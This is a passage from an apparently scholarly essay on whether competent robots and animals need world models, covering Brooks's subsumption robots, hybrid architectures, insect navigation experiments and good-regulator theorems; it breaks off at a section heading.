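In one event at a 1993 robot contest, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. The organisers provided an accurate map but did not tell the robots where they would start. Alfred found a wall, followed it, and recorded the sequence of turns. After each turn, the deliberator compared the sequence with the walls on the map until only one place fitted, then planned routes to the places where the pot might be. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event. One person had written all the code for the contest in three days. The search methods were simple and exhaustive, and Gat considered this simplicity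 the main attraction of the design, because easy methods were enough once the lower parts had made the robot's movements dependable.

In Ronald Arkin's design from the same period, a planner used a map to choose a route. A reactive controller then followed the route by adding up pushes from obstacles and a pull towards the next point, much as Allen did.

Brooks thought these hybrid architectures only moved the planner's limits a little further off. He called this the "horizon effect", a term from computer chess. A chess program that looks six moves ahead may sacrifice a pawn just to delay the loss of its queen to the seventh move, which it does not examine.

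Alfred's success partly supports his objection. People had supplied the map, and the robot had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when the pot was near. The hard problem of turning raw sensor readings into a useful description was still unsolved. But the objection is not a reason to leave out the planner. Alfred was still an improvement on Herbert, because it could accept a new map and a new destination and so got further before reaching its limits.

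The hybrid was also less new than either side implied. Brooks had pointed out in 1990 that Shakey's basic actions ran as tight loops between sensors and motors, without using the model, and that this was how it coped with blocks that were slightly out of place. Gat noted that Brooks's 1986 paper presents subsumption as compatible with the older design, because each layer can contain its own sensing, planning and acting.

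By 2018 Brooks was claiming less for his method. In the essay series *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, he described behaviour-based robotics as one of four long-running approaches to AI, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. He counted the Roomba and behaviour trees among its successes. Behaviour trees control characters in many video games and ran the factory robots of his later company, Rethink Robotics. A behaviour tree is a branching list of activities that a program checks repeatedly, running whichever ones currently apply. It reacts quickly to changes but can also store how far a task has progressed, so it resembles Gat's sequencer about as much as it resembles Allen's layers.

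### Rival explanations of the stall

In *The Relationship Between Matter and Life*, a 2001 *Nature* essay, Brooks considered why progress had slowed. He suggested that researchers might have a few parameters wrong, be working with systems or surroundings that were too simple, lack computing power, or be missing an idea about living things that nobody had yet had. He did not list the lack of world models as a possible cause. The robots' record suggests four causes, which are hard to separate.

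One is design by hand. In 1990 Brooks complained that his group had to craft a program for every behaviour, and Hartley and Pipitone's trouble came from how the layers fitted together. Tooth is useful evidence because it became reliable, with a tiny computer and no planner, after its builders changed how one layer influenced another. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Joanna Bryson also blamed the organisation of the controller. She argued that an agent becomes too complex if all its behaviours run in parallel on all the available information, and that it should attend to only part of that information at a time. Neither remedy requires a world model. However, people also designed the hybrids by hand, and the hybrids could take on new tasks.

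Weak sensors and computers may partly explain why the approach stalled. Brooks named perception as the main practical obstacle in 1990, and Herbert's loose chips alone would have prevented a long series of trials. But other robots faced the same limits, and as computers and laser sensors improved during the 1990s, robots with maps gained much more from them than any subsumption robot did.

The lack of learning may have mattered more. By 1991 Brooks's robots had learned maps, calibration, and when to run existing behaviours, but they could not learn new behaviours, and researchers had to devise a structure for each of Cog's skills. If each new ability takes months of a person's work, a robot will have few abilities whatever its architecture. This explanation is compatible with Brooks's view of models, since a learning method might in principle find the reactions that people could not write.

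The remaining explanation is that the robots lacked world models. Toto and the hybrids fit this explanation, since both did more than Herbert after their builders added maps. *Planning in Subsumption Architectures* (Chalfant, 1994) also fits it. The paper proposes keeping the subsumption layers but giving each behaviour a predictor with a small model of what its actions cause. The controller could then try out alternative plans on imagined sensor readings before it moved. But the hybrids also introduced a sequencer, ordinary programming languages and a cleaner division between parts, so their success doesn't show which change was responsible.

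The explanations predict different failures. A robot whose layers interfere with each other should go wrong even when its sensors detect everything relevant, as Allen would after its bumper was changed. If a robot fails because it lacks a model, it should do well until the right action depends on something its sensors cannot detect.

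## Acting on what cannot be sensed: the objection and the evidence from insects

The cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) argued in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* that people spend a large part of their lives acting on things they cannot sense at the time. The paper appeared in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation*, but Kirsh had finished revising it by January 1988, before Genghis walked. He was therefore making a forecast, as Brooks was.

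### What the situation can control

Kirsh accepted much of Brooks's case. He argued that a player can solve even a jigsaw puzzle, which seems to call for thought, mainly by looking. Whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap, and a correctly placed piece never gets in the way of another, so the player doesn't need to plan ahead. The player can also rely on small features such as corners. Someone who can't tell which of five pieces fits can try one and see where it catches.

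Control of this kind works if the cues are in view and no move causes harm that later moves can't undo. Kirsh listed five kinds of activity that often require more:

- dealing with other people or animals, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the range of the senses, for instance by taking precautions;
- following advice or a new recipe, which does not describe the world from one's own position;
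- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for another pot;
- doing things that nothing in the surroundings prompts, such as much of speech and music.

He thought these activities required concepts. By his definition, someone who has a concept can recognise what different things have in common and combine that with other ideas, including ideas about situations that have not occurred. For example, someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect a person on crutches, and can then recognise the friend from far away. A detector tuned to the friend's usual walk would fail. The listener has to infer the crutches, because nothing in the news looks or sounds like them.

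Some of Kirsh's examples require less internal modelling than he supposed. He argued that someone making tea for guests has to work out in advance how many cups to bring. A robot could instead carry over one cup at a time and stop when every guest has one. It could see who still needed a cup, so it would not have to keep count. But Kirsh also mentioned loading the tray so that it stays stable on the way to the parlour. If the route includes stairs, a stack of cups may look safe until the tray tilts, and by then it is too late to rearrange them.

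Kirsh allowed that finite state machines can store simple expectations, such as that one event follows another. He thought they would become unreliable when the present situation could lead to several futures that call for different actions. An agent would then have to weigh the possibilities, and he found it hard to see how it could do so without concepts. This is a reasonable challenge to Brooks, but it is not a proof, and it does not distinguish between an agent's need for memory, for a model and for concepts. A task can require memory without requiring a model, as the lamps in the corridor showed, and a model that predicts when a tray will tip need not contain concepts in Kirsh's sense.

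### Absent things and unlike things

In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) accepted that some insect-like robots worked without internal representations, but argued that these robots had faced only tasks in which the surroundings supplied a usable signal. They called other tasks "representation-hungry", the term by which philosophers now know the objection. Some of these tasks concern things that are absent, merely possible or non-existent. The rest require the same response to things that have little in common physically, such as everything that belongs to the Pope.

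Clark and Toribio used "representation" to mean a stand-in inside the agent for something that is not reliably present, where the stand-in belongs to a wider system of such stand-ins. This is a weaker requirement than a world model, since a stand-in need not predict the result of any action. They accepted that someone might one day explain these tasks without representations, but objected that the work on robots had not done so.

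A danger that is not yet visible is a good test of the claim that competent behaviour needs no internal model. Suppose a driver has enough fuel for 150 kilometres and is passing the last filling station before a gap of 200 kilometres. The gauge and the road look the same as they do where stations are plentiful, so a driver who stops only when the gauge is low will run out of fuel. A driver who fills up at every station avoids this without knowing about the gap, and so does one who reads a sign giving the distance to the next station. Stored knowledge of the road becomes necessary only if there is no sign and making needless stops is impractical.

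Much the same applies to grouping unlike things. Someone with a nut allergy has to avoid marzipan, praline and some curry sauces, which neither look nor smell alike. A printed warning on the packet gives these foods a common visible feature. Without packets, the person has to know or ask what is in each dish.

### Emergence, practice and cues

Brooks replied in part that such tasks are rarer than researchers think. He wrote that most of what people do all day is routine activity in a fairly benign world, and that puzzles which seem to require symbolic reasoning tend not to come up for robots with bodies. This is plausible for picking up cans. It is of little help to the driver, because even if he faces the long gap only once a year, he runs out of fuel if he gets it wrong.

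He only forecast that thought itself would emerge as robots and their surroundings grew more complex. He introduced this as "my feeling" and gave no mechanism. His best evidence that a robot could act on things it could not sense was Toto, which could head for a landmark out of sensor range, but it used a map to do so.

In *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) tried to explain in more detail how people could remember, imagine and plan without representations. They proposed that these are long activities in which people respond skilfully to affordances, the possibilities for action that their surroundings offer. Shared practices and tools give these activities much of their structure. On this view, a traveller preparing for a holiday never has to hold the whole plan in mind, because a calendar entry prompts the booking, the booking confirmation prompts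 the packing, and a half-filled suitcase shows what is still missing.

This describes quite well how someone carries out a trip. It is less helpful in explaining how they choose between Norway and Portugal, before there is a booking or a suitcase to respond to. Brochures and friends can supply some cues, but the traveller still has to compare two holidays that have not happened. Kiverstein and Rietveld said that they were mainly offering a conceptual framework and had not dealt with every side of the challenge. Their framework does not explain what happens in the traveller's brain during that comparison.

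Facchin argues in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that the challenge wrongly assumes that if a thing sends no signal, the surroundings contain no information about it. His example is a woman on her first visit to Milan who lands at Malpensa airport, some 60 kilometres from the city's cathedral. She has no mental map of Milan and can't perceive the cathedral, but she reaches it by following signs, consulting her phone and asking people.

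Animals and robots can also store information in their surroundings. Facchin mentions wasps that chemically mark places they have visited, and robots without memory that solved T-shaped mazes by using their position relative to the walls to store information. The robots used the method described earlier for the corridor with two lamps, so it works in practice.

Facchin gives a further example for things that lack a common signal. In *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski (1988) trained small neural networks to tell metal cylinders, which stood for mines, from rocks by their echoes. Facchin points out that even a network with no middle layer, and so with no place for what he would count as internal representations, could do this. But that network classified only about 75 per cent of new echoes correctly, while networks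 with a middle layer reached 85 to 90 per cent.

The trip to the cathedral is Facchin's strongest case, and it shows that a person can reach an unseen place without a map of the way. But the visitor still has to keep her destination in mind for an hour or more, or keep checking it on her phone, because the signs alone don't determine whether she heads for the metro or the toilets. The signs also depend on other people's knowledge of Milan. They are like the signposts that could have replaced Toto's map, and would mislead her just as badly if the metro line closed and nobody changed them.

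Facchin aims only to answer the charge that it is too early to reject representations in general until someone explains these tasks without them. He acknowledges that he is not offering such an explanation himself. He adds that representation-hunger is a very broad notion. Many cognitive scientists hold that a retinal image never determines what object produced it, since a ball twice as large and twice as far away gives the same image, and that signals from a moving body reach the brain too late to control fast movements. If so, even ordinary seeing and moving are representation-hungry, and anyone who accepts that robots do these things without representations must also accept that the challenge can be met. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't explain how the driver copes on the road without signs, so the underlying problem remains.

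### How an ant gets home

Brooks had a simpler reason for confidence: insects seemed to do so much with so few resources. His argument from evolutionary time also assumes that animals perfected perception and movement long before anything like a model appeared. Brooks cited the zoologist Rüdiger Wehner on how specialised senses spare animals much processing, and concluded that such creatures could not have complex world models and did not need them. The desert ants that Wehner studied are a good test of that conclusion.

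*Cataglyphis* ants search for dead insects on North African salt pans, where landmarks can be scarce and the heat soon destroys scent trails. In *Insect Navigation: Use of Maps or Ariadne's Thread?* (1990), Rüdiger and Sibylle Wehner described an ant that wandered for 592 metres in about 19 minutes before it found food. It then ran almost straight back to its nest, some 140 metres away, in under 7 minutes. It could not see or smell the entrance, a small hole in the ground.

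The ant does this by path integration, which means adding up its own movements. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the nest is

√(30² + 40²) = 50 metres

away, in a direction about 37 degrees west of south. Two running totals, one for east and one for north, are enough however often the ant turns. The ant gets its direction from the sky, using the sun and the pattern of polarised light.

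In *The Ant Odometer* (2006), Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf found out how the ant measures distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they lengthened some ants' legs with pig bristles and cut others' legs short. Then they let the ants head home in a second channel and recorded where each one began searching for the nest.

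| Legs on the way home | Average distance before searching |
|---|---:|
| Unchanged | 10.2 m |
| On stilts | 15.3 m |
| Shortened | 5.75 m |

The ants had evidently stored something like a number of strides on the way out. When they later walked both out and back on their altered legs, both groups searched at about the right distance.

Path integration therefore requires memory. It also depends on each stride in a given direction changing the ant's position by a fixed amount, so it includes a very small partial model of the ant's own movement. This is no more than Brooks gave his robot Allen, whose Integrate machine kept the same kind of total. But the ant's totals stand in for the nest, which is enough to answer the claim that insects never use anything to stand in for what is absent.

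The totals are not a map of the ant's surroundings. An ant moved from the feeder to unfamiliar ground runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home from the feeder, then searches for the nest in the wrong place. Ants do better on familiar ground because they also remember what the surroundings look like. An ant can follow a known route by turning until the view ahead resembles a remembered one, which again requires memory but no record of how places are connected.

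### A compass in the fly's brain

Behaviour alone rarely shows what form the stored information takes, and a wiring diagram may not either. Brooks remarked that biologists had a complete diagram of a roundworm's 302 nerve cells but still did not understand very well how the cells controlled the animal. By 2015, researchers could observe the activity of the relevant cells in a walking fly.

For *Neural Dynamics for Landmark Orientation and Angular Path Integration* (2015), Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held a fruit fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball. The image on a surrounding screen turned as the fly turned the ball, so that the fly seemed to be moving through a scene. The researchers recorded from neurons whose branches together fill a ring in the middle of the brain. One part of the ring was active at any moment, and the active part moved around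 the ring as the fly changed its heading.

When a landmark was on the screen, the patch followed it. In darkness the patch still moved as the fly turned, though errors gradually built up, and it persisted when the fly stood still. The fly therefore has a record of its heading that outlasts the sensory input. This record is unusually explicit, since an observer can read the heading from the position of the patch.

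In *Sun Navigation Requires Compass Neurons in Drosophila* (2018), Ysabel Giraldo and colleagues tested what flies use their internal compass for. Normal flies can hold a straight course by keeping an artificial sun at almost any angle, for example to their left. When the researchers silenced the compass neurons, the flies lost this ability and tended to fly towards the sun. Flying towards a light can be a simple reaction, but holding an arbitrary course relative to it apparently requires the internal compass.

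The fly's compass is clearly a form of memory, and in a narrow sense it is also a partial model. When the fly turns in darkness, the patch of activity moves by roughly the right amount, so the circuit contains information about how turning changes the fly's heading. It contains no information about where things are. Little would be lost by calling it an accumulator instead, like a car's mileage counter.

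### Prediction in a dragonfly's neck

Dragonflies provide stronger evidence of prediction. They catch flying insects in mid-air, often within half a second of taking off. The traditional explanation, which resembles the fielder's rule, is that a dragonfly steers so that the direction to its prey stays constant. This lets it intercept the prey without working out where they will meet.

In *Internal Models Direct Dragonfly Interception Steering* (2015), Matteo Mischiati and colleagues tested whether dragonflies chasing prey only react to its motion. They fitted the dragonflies with tiny reflective markers and used high-speed cameras to track the head and body separately as the animals chased fruit flies or artificial prey. The dragonflies made large turns even when the prey flew steadily, to line their bodies up with its path. If they had only been reacting to the prey's motion, they should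 have turned mainly when the prey did.

As the dragonflies' bodies turned, their heads turned the opposite way, which kept the prey in the centre of view. The head movements followed the body's with too little delay for vision to have triggered them. If vision took 40 milliseconds to produce a movement and the body was turning at 500 degrees a second, a head that only reacted would be 20 degrees behind. Mischiati and colleagues concluded that the dragonfly predicts both the effect of its own movements and the steady motion of the prey, and uses vision to react to unexpected changes.

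This is a partial world model as defined earlier, because it predicts what follows from an action. It is also exactly the case Facchin describes, in which signals about the body arrive too late. On a more modest reading, the command to turn the body also goes to the neck through a connection of fixed strength. Such a connection would be an implicit model that predicts only the next fraction of a second.

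Other hunting insects may catch prey without predicting its path. In *Interception by Two Predatory Fly Species Is Explained by a Proportional Navigation Feedback Controller* (2018), Samuel Fabian and colleagues reconstructed the flights of a robber fly and a killer fly, and found that a rule used in guided missiles reproduced them. Under this rule, the pursuer turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to the target is changing. Because the rule requires no prediction, Brooks's premise holds better for these flies than for dragonflies.

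### Whether honeybees have maps

Honeybees forage over several kilometres, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether they have mental maps. A bee with a map should be able to fly straight from one known place to another, even if it has never made that trip. James Gould (1986) reported that bees could do this when he moved them to a new starting point. Fred Dyer (1991) repeated the experiment at sites with different views. His bees took the short cut only where they could see landmarks they knew from flights to the food. Otherwise they flew in the compass direction that would have taken them from the hive to the food.

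In *Way-Finding in Displaced Clock-Shifted Bees Proves Bees Use a Cognitive Map* (2014), James Cheeseman and colleagues tried to rule out another simple explanation, that a bee remembers a home direction for each familiar landmark and uses the sun to follow it. Such a bee would have to allow for the sun's movement, which averages 15 degrees an hour, so if its internal clock were three hours slow, it should be off by about 45 degrees. The researchers put bees under a long anaesthetic to slow their clocks, moved them, and tracked them by radar. The bees set off in the wrong direction, but once they had corrected themselves, they got home as quickly and accurately as bees with normal clocks.

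Allen Cheung and a dozen colleagues replied in *Still No Convincing Evidence for Cognitive Map Use by Honeybees* (2014) that the bees could have steered by the view of the landscape, including the skyline, which doesn't change when a bee's internal clock is wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the bees didn't rely only on directions tied to the sun, but it doesn't show whether they used a map or remembered views.

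A returning forager's waggle dance indicates the distance and direction of food. In *Honeybees Infer Source Location from the Dances of Returning Foragers* (2023), Zhengwei Wang and colleagues caught bees leaving the hive after following a dance, released them elsewhere, and tracked them by radar. Suppose the dance indicates food 300 metres east of the hive, and a bee is released 200 metres north of the hive. If it only follows those instructions, it flies 300 metres east and ends up 200 metres north of the food.

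The bees first flew roughly in the direction the dance indicated. But when they began to search, they tended towards the real location of the food and away from the place where the instructions alone would have taken them. This is hard to explain if a dance conveys only a direction and a distance to fly.

A bee might still find the food without a map. If it recognises its release site, it might recall that the hive is 200 metres south and add the 300 metres east from the dance. The sum gives a course to the food without any information about how other places are arranged. In *The Internal Maps of Insects*, Barbara Webb (2019) argued more broadly that stored distances and directions, together with remembered views, explain most insect navigation without assuming that insects record how places connect, though she acknowledged that some results did not fit.

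These experiments show that bees have memory, and Wang's results support a partial model that relates at least some places to the hive, but the experiments don't establish that bees have a full map. Toto needed to store connections because walls and furniture limited where it could go, and a closed passage could force it to turn back. A flying bee rarely meets a closed passage, so distances and directions from the hive may serve it almost as well as a map.

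## What theorems about regulators say of these robots

Experiments can show what a particular bee or robot stores, but not whether everything that acts competently must store a model. Theorists have tried to settle this general question mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970). They wrote that their theorem changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory", for brains as well as for engineers.

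Researchers still cite the theorem in this way. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, mentions an advice paper for new robotics students that cites it as showing that learning the best policy entails learning a model. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, want to use it to design world models for AI systems. If the theorem is as strong as its title suggests, Brooks's robots either contained models or were poor regulators. The theorists did not apply their results to Allen or Herbert, so any verdict on these two robots is an inference from their designs and depends on how each theorem defines "regulator" and "model".

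### What Conant and Ashby proved

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a disturbance affects a system, a regulator responds, and the system's state and the response together determine an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The wind and the bird's angle of flight are disturbances, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

They first describe a good regulator as one that keeps the outcome within a set of good outcomes. For the theorem, however, they measure success by how little the outcome varies, using entropy. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits if one of the two occurs 90 per cent of the time.

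The proof is short. Suppose the water supply to a shower is sometimes too cool and sometimes too hot, the bather can tell which, and the bather already keeps the entropy of the shower's temperature as low as possible. If the bather's responses to a cool supply sometimes gave a warm shower and sometimes a cold one, the bather could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two outcomes was already more common. This would contradict the assumption that the entropy is already as low as possible, so for any given state of the supply, all the bather's responses must have the same outcome.

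The bather might still alternate between opening the hot tap and closing the cold one, if both give the same warm shower. Always choosing the same one doesn't change the outcome, and the state of the supply alone then determines what the bather does. This makes the response a function of the state, which is all Conant and Ashby require of a model. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators is a model in this sense.

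That is much weaker than the claim in their title. A bather who alternates between the taps regulates just as well without being a model. Conant and Ashby accepted this, but called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". A function can also have the same output for every state. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest best regulator is then a putter fixed at an arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. A constant angle is technically a function of the hole's position, but it contains no information about where the hole is.

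The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper's notation and unclear hypotheses and had to guess at the core of the theorem. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He pointed out that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state. A device that merely copies the state it receives would count as a model, although it has nothing to work out.

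A commenter on Wentworth's post added that low entropy need not be good. If streets tend to fill with rubbish and cleaning them works only some of the time, a regulator can make the outcome most predictable by doing nothing. Wentworth replied that, for any goal, one can define the outcome so that lowering its entropy amounts to achieving that goal, but he agreed that the original proof does not cover this.

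Suppose the outcome is whether Allen hits something in the next few seconds. With only the avoid layer running, the positions of the obstacles determine the sonar readings, apart from errors, and the readings determine the motor commands. If Allen hits nothing, the avoid layer is therefore a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. Once the wander layer is running, the same obstacles can lead to different commands, because the robot keeps picking new headings. If it still hits nothing, it is just as good a regulator but no longer a model. Brooks did not need to worry about a sense of "model" in which Allen loses its model by starting to wander.

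Allen also fits the set-up only for a moment at a time. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the system's states are fixed, but each of Allen's movements affects which obstacles it meets next. Herbert's turn at a door is likewise a function of the door, the robot's heading and whether its hand is full, but Herbert completed its whole job only once, so it is hard to call it an optimal regulator. Neither robot refutes the theorem, which allows for good regulators that are not models as long as a simpler regulator would do equally well.

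The theorem also could not refute Brooks, because his argument was about internal structure. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) points out that the theorem concerns only how a regulator's outputs depend on its inputs. Any internal structure that produces the right behaviour is compatible with it.

### Storing information for a task not yet known

Wentworth then looked for conditions under which the best regulator must contain a model. In his version, the regulator first receives data about the system and stores a summary of them. Later information determines which task it faces. The regulator must act as well as possible, using a summary that contains no more information than necessary.

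For example, suppose someone hears in the morning that the chance of rain is 20, 40 or 70 per cent, and finds out only later what they will have to wear. Carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of trouble. Getting wet is 2 units in ordinary clothes and 4 in a good suit, so the umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 50 per cent in ordinary clothes, or above 25 per cent in the suit. A person who always wears ordinary clothes needs to remember only whether the forecast was 70 per cent. A person who might have to wear either has to remember which of the three forecasts they heard.

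Wentworth proved the general result that the smallest sufficient summary of the data is equivalent to the probabilities the data give for the system's state. The result assumes that whenever two sets of data give different probabilities, at least one possible task calls for different actions. This is a more substantial sense of "model", because the regulator has to store information about the system before it receives its task. However, the summary is an estimate of the system's state and need not include the effects of the regulator's actions.

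This result does not apply to Allen's avoid layer, which always has the same task and acts on its readings almost at once. Herbert comes a little closer to meeting the result's conditions, because it detects a can and must choose a turn at a door much later. But it only ever takes cans home, so the one fact it needs to keep is whether it is holding a can, and the gap between its fingers preserves that. Toto comes closest of Brooks's robots, since it could receive its goals after it had mapped the building.

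### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Conant and Ashby considered regulation by reacting to errors primitive. In their example, a cow whose brain responds only to a fall in blood temperature can't react until that temperature has fallen, whereas nerves in the skin can detect cold air beforehand. They held that reacting to errors always leaves some variation. But if a disturbance follows a fixed pattern, a controller can eventually remove the error completely. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed the internal model principle in the 1970s to describe what such a controller must contain.

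Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm. A machine in the room adds heat at a rate d, and an air conditioner changes the temperature at a rate u, which is negative when it cools. Without either, the room drifts back to the right temperature. The rate at which x changes is

x′ = −x + u + d.

Suppose that d = 1 and that the air conditioner cools in proportion to the error, with u = −9x. Then x′ = −10x + 1, so the temperature settles where x′ = 0, with an error of 0.1 degrees. The error cannot disappear, because the air conditioner would then stop cooling while the machine kept heating. A stronger response, such as u = −99x, only reduces the error to 0.01 degrees.

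An integrator removes the error. It keeps a running total z of the error, so z′ = x, and the air conditioner now follows u = −9x − 10z. The total grows while the room is too warm and can settle only when x is zero. Once it settles, z is 0.1, so the cooling is exactly 1 and cancels the heat from the machine.

A builder who knew the value of d could have added a fixed amount of cooling instead of the integrator. But if the air conditioner then lost a fifth of its power, an error of about 0.02 would return. With the integrator, z would rise to 0.125 and the error would go back to zero.

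Control theorists count the integrator as a model because it follows the same equation as the disturbance. A constant disturbance obeys d′ = 0, and once the error has gone, the integrator obeys z′ = 0. The integrator cannot fully cancel a disturbance of another kind. If the heat grew by 0.5 per unit of time, the integrator would lag behind and leave an error of 0.05. Removing that error requires a second integrator, which lets the controller produce a steadily growing signal by itself.

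Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proved a version of the principle that applies to many kinds of system. He assumed that the error eventually becomes exactly zero, and that the controller receives no outside signal while it is zero. The controller must still cancel a disturbance that may be changing, so it has to generate the changes itself. Wonham also assumed that the whole system settles into a pattern set by the disturbance, and that the controller's states over time are enough to identify the disturbance. From this he proved that the controller contains a faithful copy of the process behind the disturbance. He also argued that the controller needs both error feedback and such a copy to keep regulation exact when the properties of the system change.

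This copy is not a world model as defined earlier. The integrator's total reflects how much heat the machine gives off, but it can't be used to work out how cool the room would become if someone turned up the air conditioner. Thobani argues that the principle's sense of "model" is too permissive even for a model of the disturbance. On ground that gradually levels out, the length of a bicycle's suspension spring matches the height of the ground under the front wheel, and by his account the bicycle meets all Wonham's conditions. But the spring contains no information about the ground ahead, and it matches the ground only because the ground keeps pushing on it. He holds that a genuine model has to make predictions that an agent uses.

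Allen only had to avoid collisions, so it did not have to meet the internal model principle's main condition, that the error become exactly zero. The principle also applies only to disturbances that the system does not affect, whereas the people around Allen could react to the robot.

Allen's forces leave an error much like the one in the room. A stronger pull towards a goal makes the robot stop closer to a wall, so a builder who wanted Allen to stop exactly 1 metre from the wall, whatever the pull, would have had to add something like an integrator. Nobody required this, so the principle does not apply to Allen. It does not apply to Herbert either, because Herbert had to grasp a can and choose the right turns but did not have to hold any quantity at an exact value against a continuing disturbance.

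### A model that an observer assigns

It is harder to exempt Allen and Herbert from a more recent theorem. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) requires only that an agent keeps things within an acceptable range, and it allows for sensors that miss much of what is going on. With these weaker requirements, it proves only that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having a model.

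The agent and its environment are treated as two machines that change in steps. At each step, the agent's internal state determines its action. The environment then changes and produces a sensor reading, which changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a **good set**, which contains every combination of agent and environment states that counts as success. A **regulating set** is a part of the good set that the two machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set that contains at least one combination.

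A much simplified version of Allen shows how this works. A person follows the robot down an endless corridor, moving one cell toward it at every step. The robot has two internal states. In "stay" it stands still, and in "flee" it moves two cells away. If its sonar then detects the person within two cells, the robot's next state is "flee", and otherwise it is "stay". The good set contains every combination in which the person is at least one cell away.

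One regulating set pairs "stay" with distances of 3 or more, and "flee" with distances of 1 and 2. When the robot is in "stay" at a distance of 3, the person comes within 2 cells and the robot switches to "flee". When it is in "flee" at 2, the distance grows to 3 and it switches to "stay". When it is in "flee" at 1, the distance grows to 2 and it keeps fleeing. Beyond 3, it stays where it is until the person comes near. The robot therefore never leaves the set.

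Virgo and colleagues use the regulating set to define a **belief map**, which assigns to each state of the agent all the environment states that appear with it in the set. The robot "believes" that the person is at least 3 cells away when it is in "stay", and 1 or 2 cells away when it is in "flee".

These beliefs have to change as a sensible person's would. If the distance is at least 3 and is about to shrink by one, it will be at least 2. If the sonar then detects the person within two cells, the distance must be exactly 2. The robot is now in "flee", and its new belief includes 2 as a possibility. The belief is vaguer than it could be, which the theory permits because an agent may forget things, but it must not rule out anything that is still possible.

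The proof that this always works is short. Suppose the agent is in any given state and the environment is in one of the states that the belief map assigns to it. This pair of states belongs to the regulating set, so the pair one step later does too. The new environment state is therefore among those assigned to the agent's new state. This holds for every environment state the agent considered possible, so its beliefs never wrongly rule out a possibility. Because the regulating set lies within the good set, the agent always "believes" that it is succeeding. The argument also works in reverse, so an agent with consistent beliefs of this kind is a good regulator.

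An agent can have more than one regulating set, and each gives it different beliefs. The table compares the set just described with the largest one for the same robot.

| State of the robot | Distances it "believes" possible | Distances with the largest regulating set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stay | 3 or more | 2 or more |
| Flee | 1 or 2 | 1 or more |

With the largest set, the fleeing robot "believes" only that the person has not reached it. Nothing inside the robot determines which interpretation is right. Virgo and colleagues accept this and hold that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

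The beliefs can also be nearly empty. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. If it does its job, the theorem assigns it the belief that the world is in one of the states in its regulating set. The doorstop never changes, so its belief stays the same whatever happens around it. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with the interpretation of a detective, whose beliefs change as the evidence rules out suspects. For the same reason, they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer should always start by building a model.

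Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, found a similar problem with the kind of model in control theory. They define a model as a simpler system that changes in step with a more complicated one. By this definition, one of two unconnected clocks is a model of the pair, although it gives no information about the other clock.

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues applies to the real Allen in any situation where it reliably avoids collisions. The moving obstacles in Brooks's trials were slow, and someone running at the robot might well have hit it, so an observer would have to leave runners out of the regulating set. The theorem also covers only machines without randomness, so the observer would have to treat each sonar error as already fixed by the environment. Allen's model is less trivial than a doorstop's because Allen's internal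 state changes with what is nearby. But with only the avoid layer running, its beliefs would cover little beyond what its recent sonar readings indicate.

Herbert's job was to achieve a result rather than maintain a condition, but an observer could define the good set as all the situations from which it can still bring a can home. What Herbert "believes" then depends on where the observer draws the boundary between the robot and its environment. If the hand is part of the robot, a full hand corresponds to the belief that Herbert is somewhere from which its return rules lead home. That belief lasts for the whole journey and is relevant to every turn. If the robot consists only of its electronics, the full hand is part of the environment, and no internal state lasts longer than three seconds. Herbert behaves the same way in this case, but its beliefs cover little more than what it has just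 sensed.

Brooks could have accepted this theorem without changing his views, because it does not require the robot to contain a part that describes the world. The observer has to know how the environment works before attributing a model of it to the robot. Proving that someone could recover a model from an agent's behaviour alone takes a stronger assumption about the agent than this theorem makes, such as that it can pursue many different goals.

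## What the theorem on general agents proves, and whether the robots test it

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is reasonably good at reaching many different goals, anyone who can set its goals and see its choices can work out how its environment responds to actions. The observer needs a list of the possible situations and actions, but doesn't have to know how the environment works or look inside the agent.

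The Google DeepMind researchers say they are examining the view in Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation*. By their account, Brooks proposed that all intelligent behaviour can emerge "without needing to learn explicit representations of the world". They think the success of agents trained without a separate model largely supports this, but point to growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models. The theorem is about implicit models, so it is compatible with the claim they attribute to Brooks. It contradicts the stronger claim that competence never requires a model of any kind, but only for agents that meet its premises.

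### What the theorem assumes

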